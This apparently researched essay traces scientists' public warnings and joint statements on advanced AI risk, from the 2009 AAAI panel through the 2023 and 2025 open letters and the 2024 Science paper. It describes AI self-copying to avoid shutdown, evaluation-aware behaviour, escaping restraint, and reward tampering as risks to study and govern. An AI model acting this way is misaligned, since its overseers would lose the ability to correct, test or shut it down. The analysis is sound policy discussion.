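# Scientists' Public Statements on Managing Advanced AI Risk, and Their Influence

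## What the scientists are warning about, and how the warnings began

Since 2014 a number of prominent scientists have publicly warned about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems at least as capable as today's best, including systems that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. They have signed open letters, written journal papers, testified before legislators and given interviews. Many also expect large benefits from the technology. They disagree about whether people can manage the dangers by preparing in advance, and how. Some would rely on research and good engineering, some want binding law, and others think that neither will be ready in time unless development slows down. A few regard the largest dangers as imaginary. Their views depend a good deal on which danger they have in mind.

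### Misuse, loss of control and existential risk

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with the help of AI. A thief who cannot program might have a chatbot write software to break into a hospital's records. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Biology is the field where misuse could kill the most people. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, that AI help with tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

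Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a firm instructs a system to keep its website running whatever happens. Because a shutdown would take the website offline, the system copies itself to machines that the firm's engineers cannot reach, though nobody intended any harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, classed loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. According to AAP's summary of the review, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

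Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Such a loss would occur if AI systems came to run the world's farms, factories and armies in pursuit of aims that nobody chose, and the people still alive could not take back control. The term describes the scale of a disaster, not its cause. Misuse can therefore be existential, since a terrorist could cause a disaster on this scale by using AI to design a plague. A loss of control would not be existential if a runaway program only ruined one company's accounts.

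The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists misuse among the risks that real incidents already show more clearly. There can be no past cases of an existential disaster, so the scientists who fear one have to argue from how AI systems work and from smaller failures. Much of the disagreement among them is about how much this kind of argument can show.

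### The sceptical panel of 2009

Some AI researchers examined the risks of advanced AI before the public warnings began, and most of them came away unworried. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They conferred by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for modifying genetic material.

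In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel's subgroup on these questions suggested that the field explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. The chairs saw only one parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting, a shared sense of responsibility. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments, prompted by fast advances in their techniques. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its practitioners were open about finding the pace somewhat disappointing.

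Even so, the panel wanted research on understanding and verifying the full range of complex systems' behaviour, to minimise surprises. It also wanted work on defences against malicious software that learns, although the chairs knew of no such attack at the time. The panel recommended this early preparation while thinking catastrophe improbable, so supporting such preparation does not require expecting catastrophe.

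The New York Times gave its readers a different impression of the panel. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, the newspaper ran a front-page story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the blogger thought read a little like bad science fiction. The headline had some basis, since one panel member, David McAllester, told the blogger that machines would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. But it gave prominence to the minority view, and the chairs' sceptical summary came out only the following month. The panel's one lasting institutional result was Stanford's standing study of AI and its effects, which Horvitz (2014) traced back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

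### The public warnings of 2014 and 2015

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, described a change of mood in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. In 2009, he recalled, the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, and he gave technical reasons for the change. After half a century of effort, machines were beginning to see and hear. Deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on examples, had started to succeed once computing power and data had grown by several orders of magnitude. Companies were also investing on a scale new to the field. Selman added that the researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching had no consensus on what to do about it.

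The first of the widely read warnings came mostly from physicists. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist, wrote an article for The Independent with Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Starting from the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, they argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine that did so could repeatedly improve its own design. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to a people who learn that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

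They also made a narrower, practical complaint that little serious research on these questions went on outside four non-profit institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on that centre's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014). This connection is a reason to check the complaint, but it does not make it wrong, and the sceptics of 2009 had also wanted more research.

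Hawking made his best-known statement in December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked him about the new software that helped him to communicate. He replied that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such an AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also gave the contrasting view of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". In May, Hawking and his co-authors had warned that AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The BBC's report does not include that condition, and many readers met the warning in this shorter form.

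On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark had helped to found the year before, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and attached a list of research topics ranging from law and economics to computer security. They did not mention extinction or ask for regulation or a slowdown in the work. Such a mild text could attract very different people. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed at the outset, according to CSER's notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the time the AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open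 Letter*, listed stories about it in thirteen news outlets. Within days of the letter's publication, Elon Musk had promised money for grants to fund the research it recommended.

At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel, including both chairs, are among the letter's prominent signatories. Their signatures are weak evidence that they changed their minds, because nothing in the letter contradicts the panel's conclusions, and a researcher who still thought an intelligence explosion unlikely could sign it in good conscience. Selman's slides are better evidence of a change of mind.

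Four of the signatories matter especially for what came later. Geoffrey Hinton was then at the University of Toronto and Google, Yoshua Bengio was at the Université de Montréal, and Yann LeCun headed Facebook's AI laboratory. All three had kept working on neural networks through years when, as Selman noted, many of their colleagues had given up on them. Their reputations rose when the method succeeded. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Hinton won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio now chairs the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Russell owes his standing to the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig and from which much of the field learned its subject.

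Journalists turn to these scientists because a reporter can establish a Nobel laureate's credentials in two words, and because a warning from someone who helped build the technology makes a better story than one from an outsider. Their expertise is relevant to how these systems learn and how well engineers can predict what they will do. It is much less relevant to whether governments can enforce a rule or rival companies will keep a promise, which is a good part of the dispute about managing the risk. The prizes don't settle the technical questions either, because the winners disagree. LeCun rejects the fear of extinction that Hinton and Bengio express.

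### The Asilomar principles and Hawking's Lisbon speech

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met, to see whether the field could agree on how to handle AI. The organisers compiled existing proposals, surveyed the participants before the meeting, had small groups revise the drafts, and then polled everyone on each version. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), it kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. That figure covers only the people at one conference, whose organiser existed to promote the subject, so it does not measure opinion across the field.

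Two of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal directly with management. Under principle 20, people should plan for advanced AI and manage it with care and resources in proportion to its importance. Principle 21 adds that its risks, including existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so even a very small chance of extinction can still require a large effort. The principle gives no figure for that chance, so people who put it at one in ten and people who put it at one in a million can both sign and still disagree completely about how much to spend. Other principles went further than the 2015 letter by calling for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy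 themselves.

Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close. He worried far more about lost jobs and about a terrorist with an AI system. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view of the principle. He argued that cryptography researchers assume the worst case, and that safety researchers who did the same would lose little if they turned out to be wrong. This holds only if the preparations take few resources. Bengio's comment at the time was about misuse. He thought that people were more likely to use AI irresponsibly or maliciously in a violent and unequal society, and he considered a fairer distribution of its benefits part of safety.

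In October 2015, Hawking answered questions from Reddit users and explained his reasoning more fully than the BBC's sentence had. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the answers. Hawking argued that once a machine is better than people at designing AI, it can improve itself without their help and may become far more intelligent than they are. Whatever its goal, it will probably try to survive and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any goal, a point he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. People may then lose resources they need. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and he compared humanity to ants whose hill will be flooded by an engineer's hydroelectric project.

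Hawking also found grounds for hope in this argument. Evolution did not shape a machine's goals, so its designers can in principle give it any goals they like, if they learn how. He thought that learning how might take decades and that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, so he concluded that the research should begin at once. Starting early improves the odds that the research will be finished before human-level AI arrives but doesn't guarantee it, and Hawking offered no plan for what to do if the research is finished too late.

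Hawking's last major statement on the subject was a speech by video link to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. Ingham quoted it at length in *Stephen Hawking*. Hawking listed the dangers: autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, the loss of millions of jobs, and an AI with a will of its own that could destroy humanity. He said people would need "best practice and effective management" in every part of the work on AI to control it and remove its dangers as far as possible. He called for research across disciplines and cited a draft report by members of the European Parliament, who wanted urgent regulation and a European agency for robotics and AI. He described himself as an optimist who believed "we can create AI for the good of the world", as quoted in The Irish Times' *AI might be best and worst thing to happen to humanity*. But people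 had to recognise the dangers, he said, and "prepare for its consequences well in advance", a remark also reported in VOA's *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017).

This is one of the plainest statements of the view that preparation can manage the risk, but it is unclear how confident Hawking was of it. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, recalled that only a week earlier Hawking had told Wired that AI would eventually replace humans altogether, and in Lisbon he said of the outcome that "we just don't know". His optimism seems to be more a belief about what people could do than a forecast of what they would do. He did not say what best practice consists of or who would enforce it, and he did not ask for a halt.

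Much of the speech also reused earlier material. Hawking took several sentences nearly word for word from the 2015 open letter and others from the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the transcript of a talk he had given in October 2016. His line about people who might be "infinitely helped" by AI, sidelined or destroyed closely matches what Carpenter, the optimist, had told the BBC in 2014. This is common in public speaking, but it means that treating every warning from these years as an independent judgement would count some judgements twice.

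### Four checks for influence

Hawking believed the warnings had worked. In Cambridge in 2016 and again in Lisbon, he recalled the call for more research that he and others had made in 2014, and said he was glad that "someone was listening to me". He may have been right, and the research did grow afterwards. But attribution means showing that a statement caused a later event, not just that it came first, and four checks can help with this.

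The simplest check is timing. The statement has to come before the decision-makers settled the matter, which may be months before they announced their decision. Passing this check proves very little, because in any busy year many statements come before many decisions.

Explicit citation is stronger evidence of influence. The people who acted name the statement as a reason, preferably in working papers they did not write for publicity. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) recites the Asilomar principles, which proves that its drafters knew them. But politicians also cite scientists to lend authority to decisions they have already made, and officials sometimes follow advice without naming its source.

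The check of fit compares what the scientists asked for with what the decision-makers did. A close match on an unusual detail is much stronger evidence of influence than a match on a general aim such as "safer AI", which dozens of other people will have urged in the same month.

Selman attributed his colleagues' change of mind between 2009 and 2014 chiefly to machines that had begun to see and hear, though the dates alone might suggest that Hawking and the newspapers were responsible. The same progress may have prompted the warnings, in which case the warnings and the researchers' new concern would have the same cause.

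An invented example shows how the checks combine. In March, forty scientists publish a letter asking the government of a small country to open a laboratory that would test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before their release. In September, the science minister announces 20 million euros for AI safety and praises the letter in her speech. The timing is consistent with influence and the minister cites the letter, but the money goes to university grants and no laboratory opens. A budget draft from January, before the letter, already contains 15 million euros for the same grants. In June, a chatbot at the tax office wrongly tells thousands of pensioners that they owe money, and the opposition blames the minister. On this evidence, the scientists may have helped to raise the sum from 15 to 20 million, and they certainly gave the minister a respectable source to quote,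 but nobody could show that they caused the programme. A memo in which her officials cited the letter to justify the increase would establish its influence only on the extra five million euros.

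## How joint statements are written and signed

A joint statement is a text that many people publish under their names, such as an open letter or a one-sentence declaration. Three on advanced AI are especially well known. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence about the risk of extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

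A small group writes a joint statement. Everyone else can sign it or decline, but cannot change the wording, so people who sign the same statement often hold different opinions.

### From the first draft to the release

The idea for a statement can come from an advocacy organisation or from a researcher who takes it to one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, credited the idea of the extinction statement to David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, according to a CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire. The Future of Life Institute wrote its own two texts. For the pause letter, its staff consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. At Asilomar, by contrast,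 the participants themselves had revised the principles.

Organisers then recruit well-known people in private, because a letter that opens with famous names gets more attention. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the pause letter's early signatories, reported that the institute had personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The early names also help bring in more signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed, seeing that its main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact".

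Signatures can be hard to verify. The institute sent out the pause letter under embargo, which meant recipients were to keep it private until an agreed time. Somebody shared it on social media too early, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to open it to the public. Some people on the list said they had never signed. The institute answered that it had improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it remained unclear how many names further down were false. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

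The Future of Life Institute now distinguishes two levels of checking on its open letters. It marks a signature as verified if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or have found a public declaration that they signed. Everyone else on a published list has passed an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a team member. The email check shows only that someone controls an address, which is good evidence of identity if the address belongs to a university department but poor evidence if anybody could have opened it.

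Totals in the tens of thousands deserve less trust than the names at the top. In July 2026, the site of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaign group. On launch day, plex (2025) guessed in a forum post, also titled *Statement on Superintelligence*, that signatures given through Ekō undergo lighter checks. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015 signatures for the same statement. The two counts may come from different dates or include different petitions.

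Organisers also choose the day of release. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023 to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives were due to discuss AI regulation, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A date like this makes the headlines more useful to those attending. It also makes the timing almost worthless as evidence of influence, because the officials had already put AI on their agenda. The Future of Life Institute instead released its superintelligence statement together with an opinion poll.

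The public campaign begins after the launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* offers supporters ready-written posts to share and a template to which organisations can add their logo. Signatures can then accumulate within hours. On 22 October 2025, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories, while Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported more than 1,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (2025) was advertising more than 15,000. Anyone could sign by then, so the growth indicates public support but is weak evidence of scientists' views.

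### Breadth against precision

A more detailed statement gives governments and companies more to act on, but it also gives potential signatories more to object to. The three statements differ in how much detail they include.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, is the most precise of the statements. It opens by citing the Asilomar principle on planning for advanced AI, then says that "this level of planning and management is not happening". The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Other research and the sale of existing products could continue. The institute listed six further measures, including tracking large concentrations of computing power.

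Even this request was unclear, because there was no agreed way to tell whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4 before it was built. The institute later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, which was workable but was not in the text people had signed.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that left out nearly everything a reader could dispute. Signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), Hendrycks explained that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". Fortune's writer gave a less flattering reason why company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario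 Amodei of Anthropic had signed, which was that the statement made their technology seem powerful and committed them to nothing. Both explanations can be true. Leaving out the details allowed both Altman and Bengio to sign, although only Bengio had signed the pause letter, but it also meant that, as DW noted, the statement doesn't indicate how severe the risk is, what to do about it or who should do it.

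The signatories of the 30-word superintelligence statement of 2025 call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers would build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the project. The text does not specify who would judge the consensus, how much public support is enough, or which authority would enforce the prohibition. A 
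preamble outside the 30 words defines superintelligence as systems able to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's launch announcement, as reproduced by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it more loosely, referring only to "most cognitive tasks".

Signatories have read these few words in conflicting ways. Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Bengio described the research needed "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to think scientists could one day meet the safety condition. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence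 would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody can meet the condition and the prohibition is permanent. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, took "superintelligence" to be the technology companies' word for products that groom children and sell advertising.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, was among those who objected that the statement lacked any detail on how a moratorium would work and that a workable one would be hard to design. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported the exchange and put the number of signatures at over 50,000. Alexander's defence is reasonable, since governments often agree on an aim before they agree on a rule, but it is less convincing where the signatories disagree about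 the aim itself, as Bengio and Fry appear to.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the 2023 pause letter at its launch, and Struckman and Kupiec, in their study of early signatories, reported over 50,000 within two months. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories for the extinction statement of the same year in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
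|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 on the letter; in the press by 29 March | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Length | Several paragraphs | 22 words | 30 words |
| Request | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority; no specific measure | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support |
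| Number of signatories | Over 1,100 at launch; over 50,000 within two months | Over 350 at launch | Over 700 in the first press counts; 71,390 by July 2026 |
| Kinds of signatories | AI researchers, other academics, technology executives, members of the public | AI researchers, heads of leading AI companies, scholars from other fields, public figures | AI researchers, five Nobel laureates, former officials, religious leaders, celebrities, members of the public |
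| Notable absentees | Hinton; LeCun; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | LeCun and the leaders of Meta | LeCun; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The company heads signed only the statement that contained no specific demands on them. The superintelligence statement had a broad range of other signatories, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

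### Common knowledge among experts

According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is meant to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks, which people can find difficult to raise, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two professors in the same department, Ana and Ben, both worry about loss of control, but each keeps quiet because each expects the other to find the worry ridiculous. They might learn from an anonymous survey that many researchers share the concern, but Ana would still not know that Ben does. When both their names appear on a public list, Ana learns that Ben is worried, and she knows that he can see her name. Either can now propose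 a seminar on the subject without much fear of looking foolish to the other.

Nobody in this example has changed their mind or heard a new argument. If the statement worked as the center intended, it would mainly have affected what experts were willing to say aloud, and surveys of their private beliefs could miss that effect completely. A short text also helps because Ana can be fairly sure that Ben has read 22 words, but much less sure that he has finished a long letter.

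A list of signatories can also create a false impression of agreement, because it omits people who read the text and declined to sign. A reader who sees 350 names learns that a concern is respectable, but not whether most experts share it. The preamble to the superintelligence statement uses the phrase "common knowledge" for a different purpose, to show how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". That is support for a policy, and a person can be very worried about extinction and still think a prohibition is unworkable.

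### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the pause letter's early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, and nearly all the early signatories at MIT, because emails between MIT addresses were certain to reach the inbox. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 of the contributors in person, and the rest filled in questionnaires with separate questions about whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

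Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had really expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand said that people who sign such a document never agree with all of it but weigh it up, and that on average its sentiment matched his own.

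Only a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk. One of them, the software specialist James Koppel, argued that even a one percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Far more talked about dangers they could already see. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, called the rush to release poorly understood products "bad engineering" and asked what would happen if railway builders worked the same way. Others feared for jobs, or did not want a handful of companies to hold so much power.

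The interviewees signed to influence somebody, though not always the laboratories that the letter addressed. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Winfield had regulators in mind and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, a researcher on the reliability of AI models, would have been content with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. The interviewees shared a belief that development was moving too fast and that the free market should not govern it alone.

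The study was coursework and was not peer-reviewed, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not reply. Signatories who felt misrepresented by the press may have been the most eager to talk, which would exaggerate the amount of dissent. The early signatories may also differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The study therefore cannot establish what share of all signatories had doubts, but its 37 contributions are enough to show that respected scientists signed the letter while rejecting much of it.

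### What a signature tells a reader

Signers can have such reservations even about a text as short as the 22-word extinction statement. Two days after it came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category of serious problems. The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he concluded that he "should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

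Signing the extinction statement does not show how likely a person thinks extinction is, or how soon they think it might come. Horvitz signed it 14 years after co-chairing the panel that was sceptical of any large-scale loss of control. He may have changed his mind, or he may still think the danger improbable but too large to ignore.

A properly verified signature shows that the named person was willing to endorse the text publicly. After Altman and Amodei signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, they could not easily dismiss the risk as a fantasy of people who knew nothing about the technology, and journalists could hold them to the statement.

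The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as scientists, and Altman among the other figures. Amodei and Hassabis have had scientific careers, but they also run companies with a large stake in how governments treat AI, and any count of the scientists on the list includes them.

The lists also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some people more than once. Bengio and Russell signed all three statements and advised on drafting the pause letter. Isola signed both 2023 texts, as did Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

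Absences are even harder to interpret than signatures. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he worked at Google. He left the company in May so that he could speak freely, and by the end of the month he was the first signatory of the extinction statement. His absence in March did not mean he was unworried. LeCun's absence from all three lists does reflect disagreement, but readers know this from his other statements. Most researchers whose names are missing have left no such record, and they may have objected to one phrase, feared trouble with an employer or never been invited.

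Organisers could remove some of this uncertainty by letting signatories explain themselves. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in research, prints comments from signatories who wish to add one. With that option, Schneier could have written that he did not expect extinction, and Vardi could have listed the lines he rejected. Such comments would also have made both statements look less united, which an organiser trying to show the breadth of a concern may not want.

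## The case that preparation and regulation can manage the risk

Some scientists have gone beyond short joint statements and published plans. The fullest is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who, like Bengio and Hinton, has won the Turing Award. Some come from outside computing, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the article appeared. Several have ties to AI companies. Jeff Clune, for example, advised Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan took a job there after the group wrote the manuscript.

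The authors call their article a consensus paper, meaning that it sets out what people of differing views agree on, not that their whole field agrees. They believe people can manage the risk, but not that they necessarily will: "There is a responsible path, if we have the wisdom to take it."

### The argument of the Science article

The authors' reasoning has seven steps:

1. AI is improving fast and has room to continue. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year. Each year AI chips also became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger.
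2. Nothing fundamental stops progress at the human level. Society therefore has to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.
3. Companies are building systems that act on their own, and these may pursue goals that nobody intended. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want, and the training never covers every situation that the system will meet.
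4. People may be unable to restrain such a system. It could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across the world's servers or exploit security flaws that it had earlier written into software. Companies and armies might also hand over control voluntarily, because checking an AI's decisions is slow and their competitors have stopped doing it.
5. Society is not keeping up. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and existing rules barely deal with autonomous systems.
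6. Being unprepared costs far more than preparing too early, so the work should begin before anybody is sure of the danger.
7. Government oversight has reduced the risks of medicines, finance and nuclear energy. Technical research, combined with rules that adapt to the pace of progress, could do the same for AI.

The authors' optimism depends heavily on the comparison with medicines, finance and nuclear energy, because a campaigner for a permanent halt could accept everything else here.

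### Technical research and a third of the budget

Bengio and his co-authors do not expect safety problems to disappear as models grow, so they want dedicated research, part of it aimed at making AI reliably safe. Researchers need ways to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, and to make systems behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. They also need to understand how large models work inside, since at present they can only test them by trial and error. Bengio and his co-authors also want research on how to reduce bias and include many populations' values, and on failures that had so far appeared only in theory or in laboratories, such as a system taking control of its own reward signal.

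Other research would help regulators, or limit the damage when safety measures fail. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a small change in the instructions or a later upgrade may bring the ability out. Researchers also have to find out whether a model is inclined to use its abilities, which is difficult if it behaves well only when watched. The paper also calls for better defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats. It predicts that AI systems will eventually get around defences made by people, and that stronger defences would rely on AI that has to be made safe first.

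To pay for this, they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The authors do not base the fraction on an estimate of what the research would cost or specify what spending counts toward it. Their list includes measuring what models can do, which companies do anyway, so a company could meet part of the target by relabelling existing work.

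They also acknowledge that they "do not know if technical work can fundamentally solve these challenges in time".

### Duties for governments and companies

The governance half of the plan starts with national institutions that have expert staff, far more money than almost any government planned to give them, and authority to act quickly. These institutions would concentrate on the few most powerful systems and leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research alone. Developers would register the powerful systems and report incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Outside auditors would have access from the start of development. They could examine a model's internal workings and train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

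The most demanding proposal, from Bengio and colleagues, would put the burden of proof on developers. The developer of a frontier model would have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Regulators would set the limits, hire experts to challenge the argument, and hold the company liable if its claims proved false. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on developers because current tests easily miss problems and governments may not acquire enough expertise of their own in time. Developers know their systems best, but they also have the strongest motive for judging them safe, so the arrangement depends on how good the outside experts are.

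Two of the authors, Bengio and Russell, had already taken this view in public. In October 2023, Bengio asked developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Russell added that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

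"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress," published in Science, recommends that governments be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems, limit those systems' autonomy in key roles in society, and require security that could withstand foreign state hackers. It also recommends that governments be ready to halt development if they find worrying capabilities, whereas the 2023 pause letter asked for an immediate halt. Until the laws are ready, it calls for companies to publish "if-then" commitments that specify which safety measures they will take if a model shows particular dangerous capabilities.

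### A rule triggered by a dangerous capability

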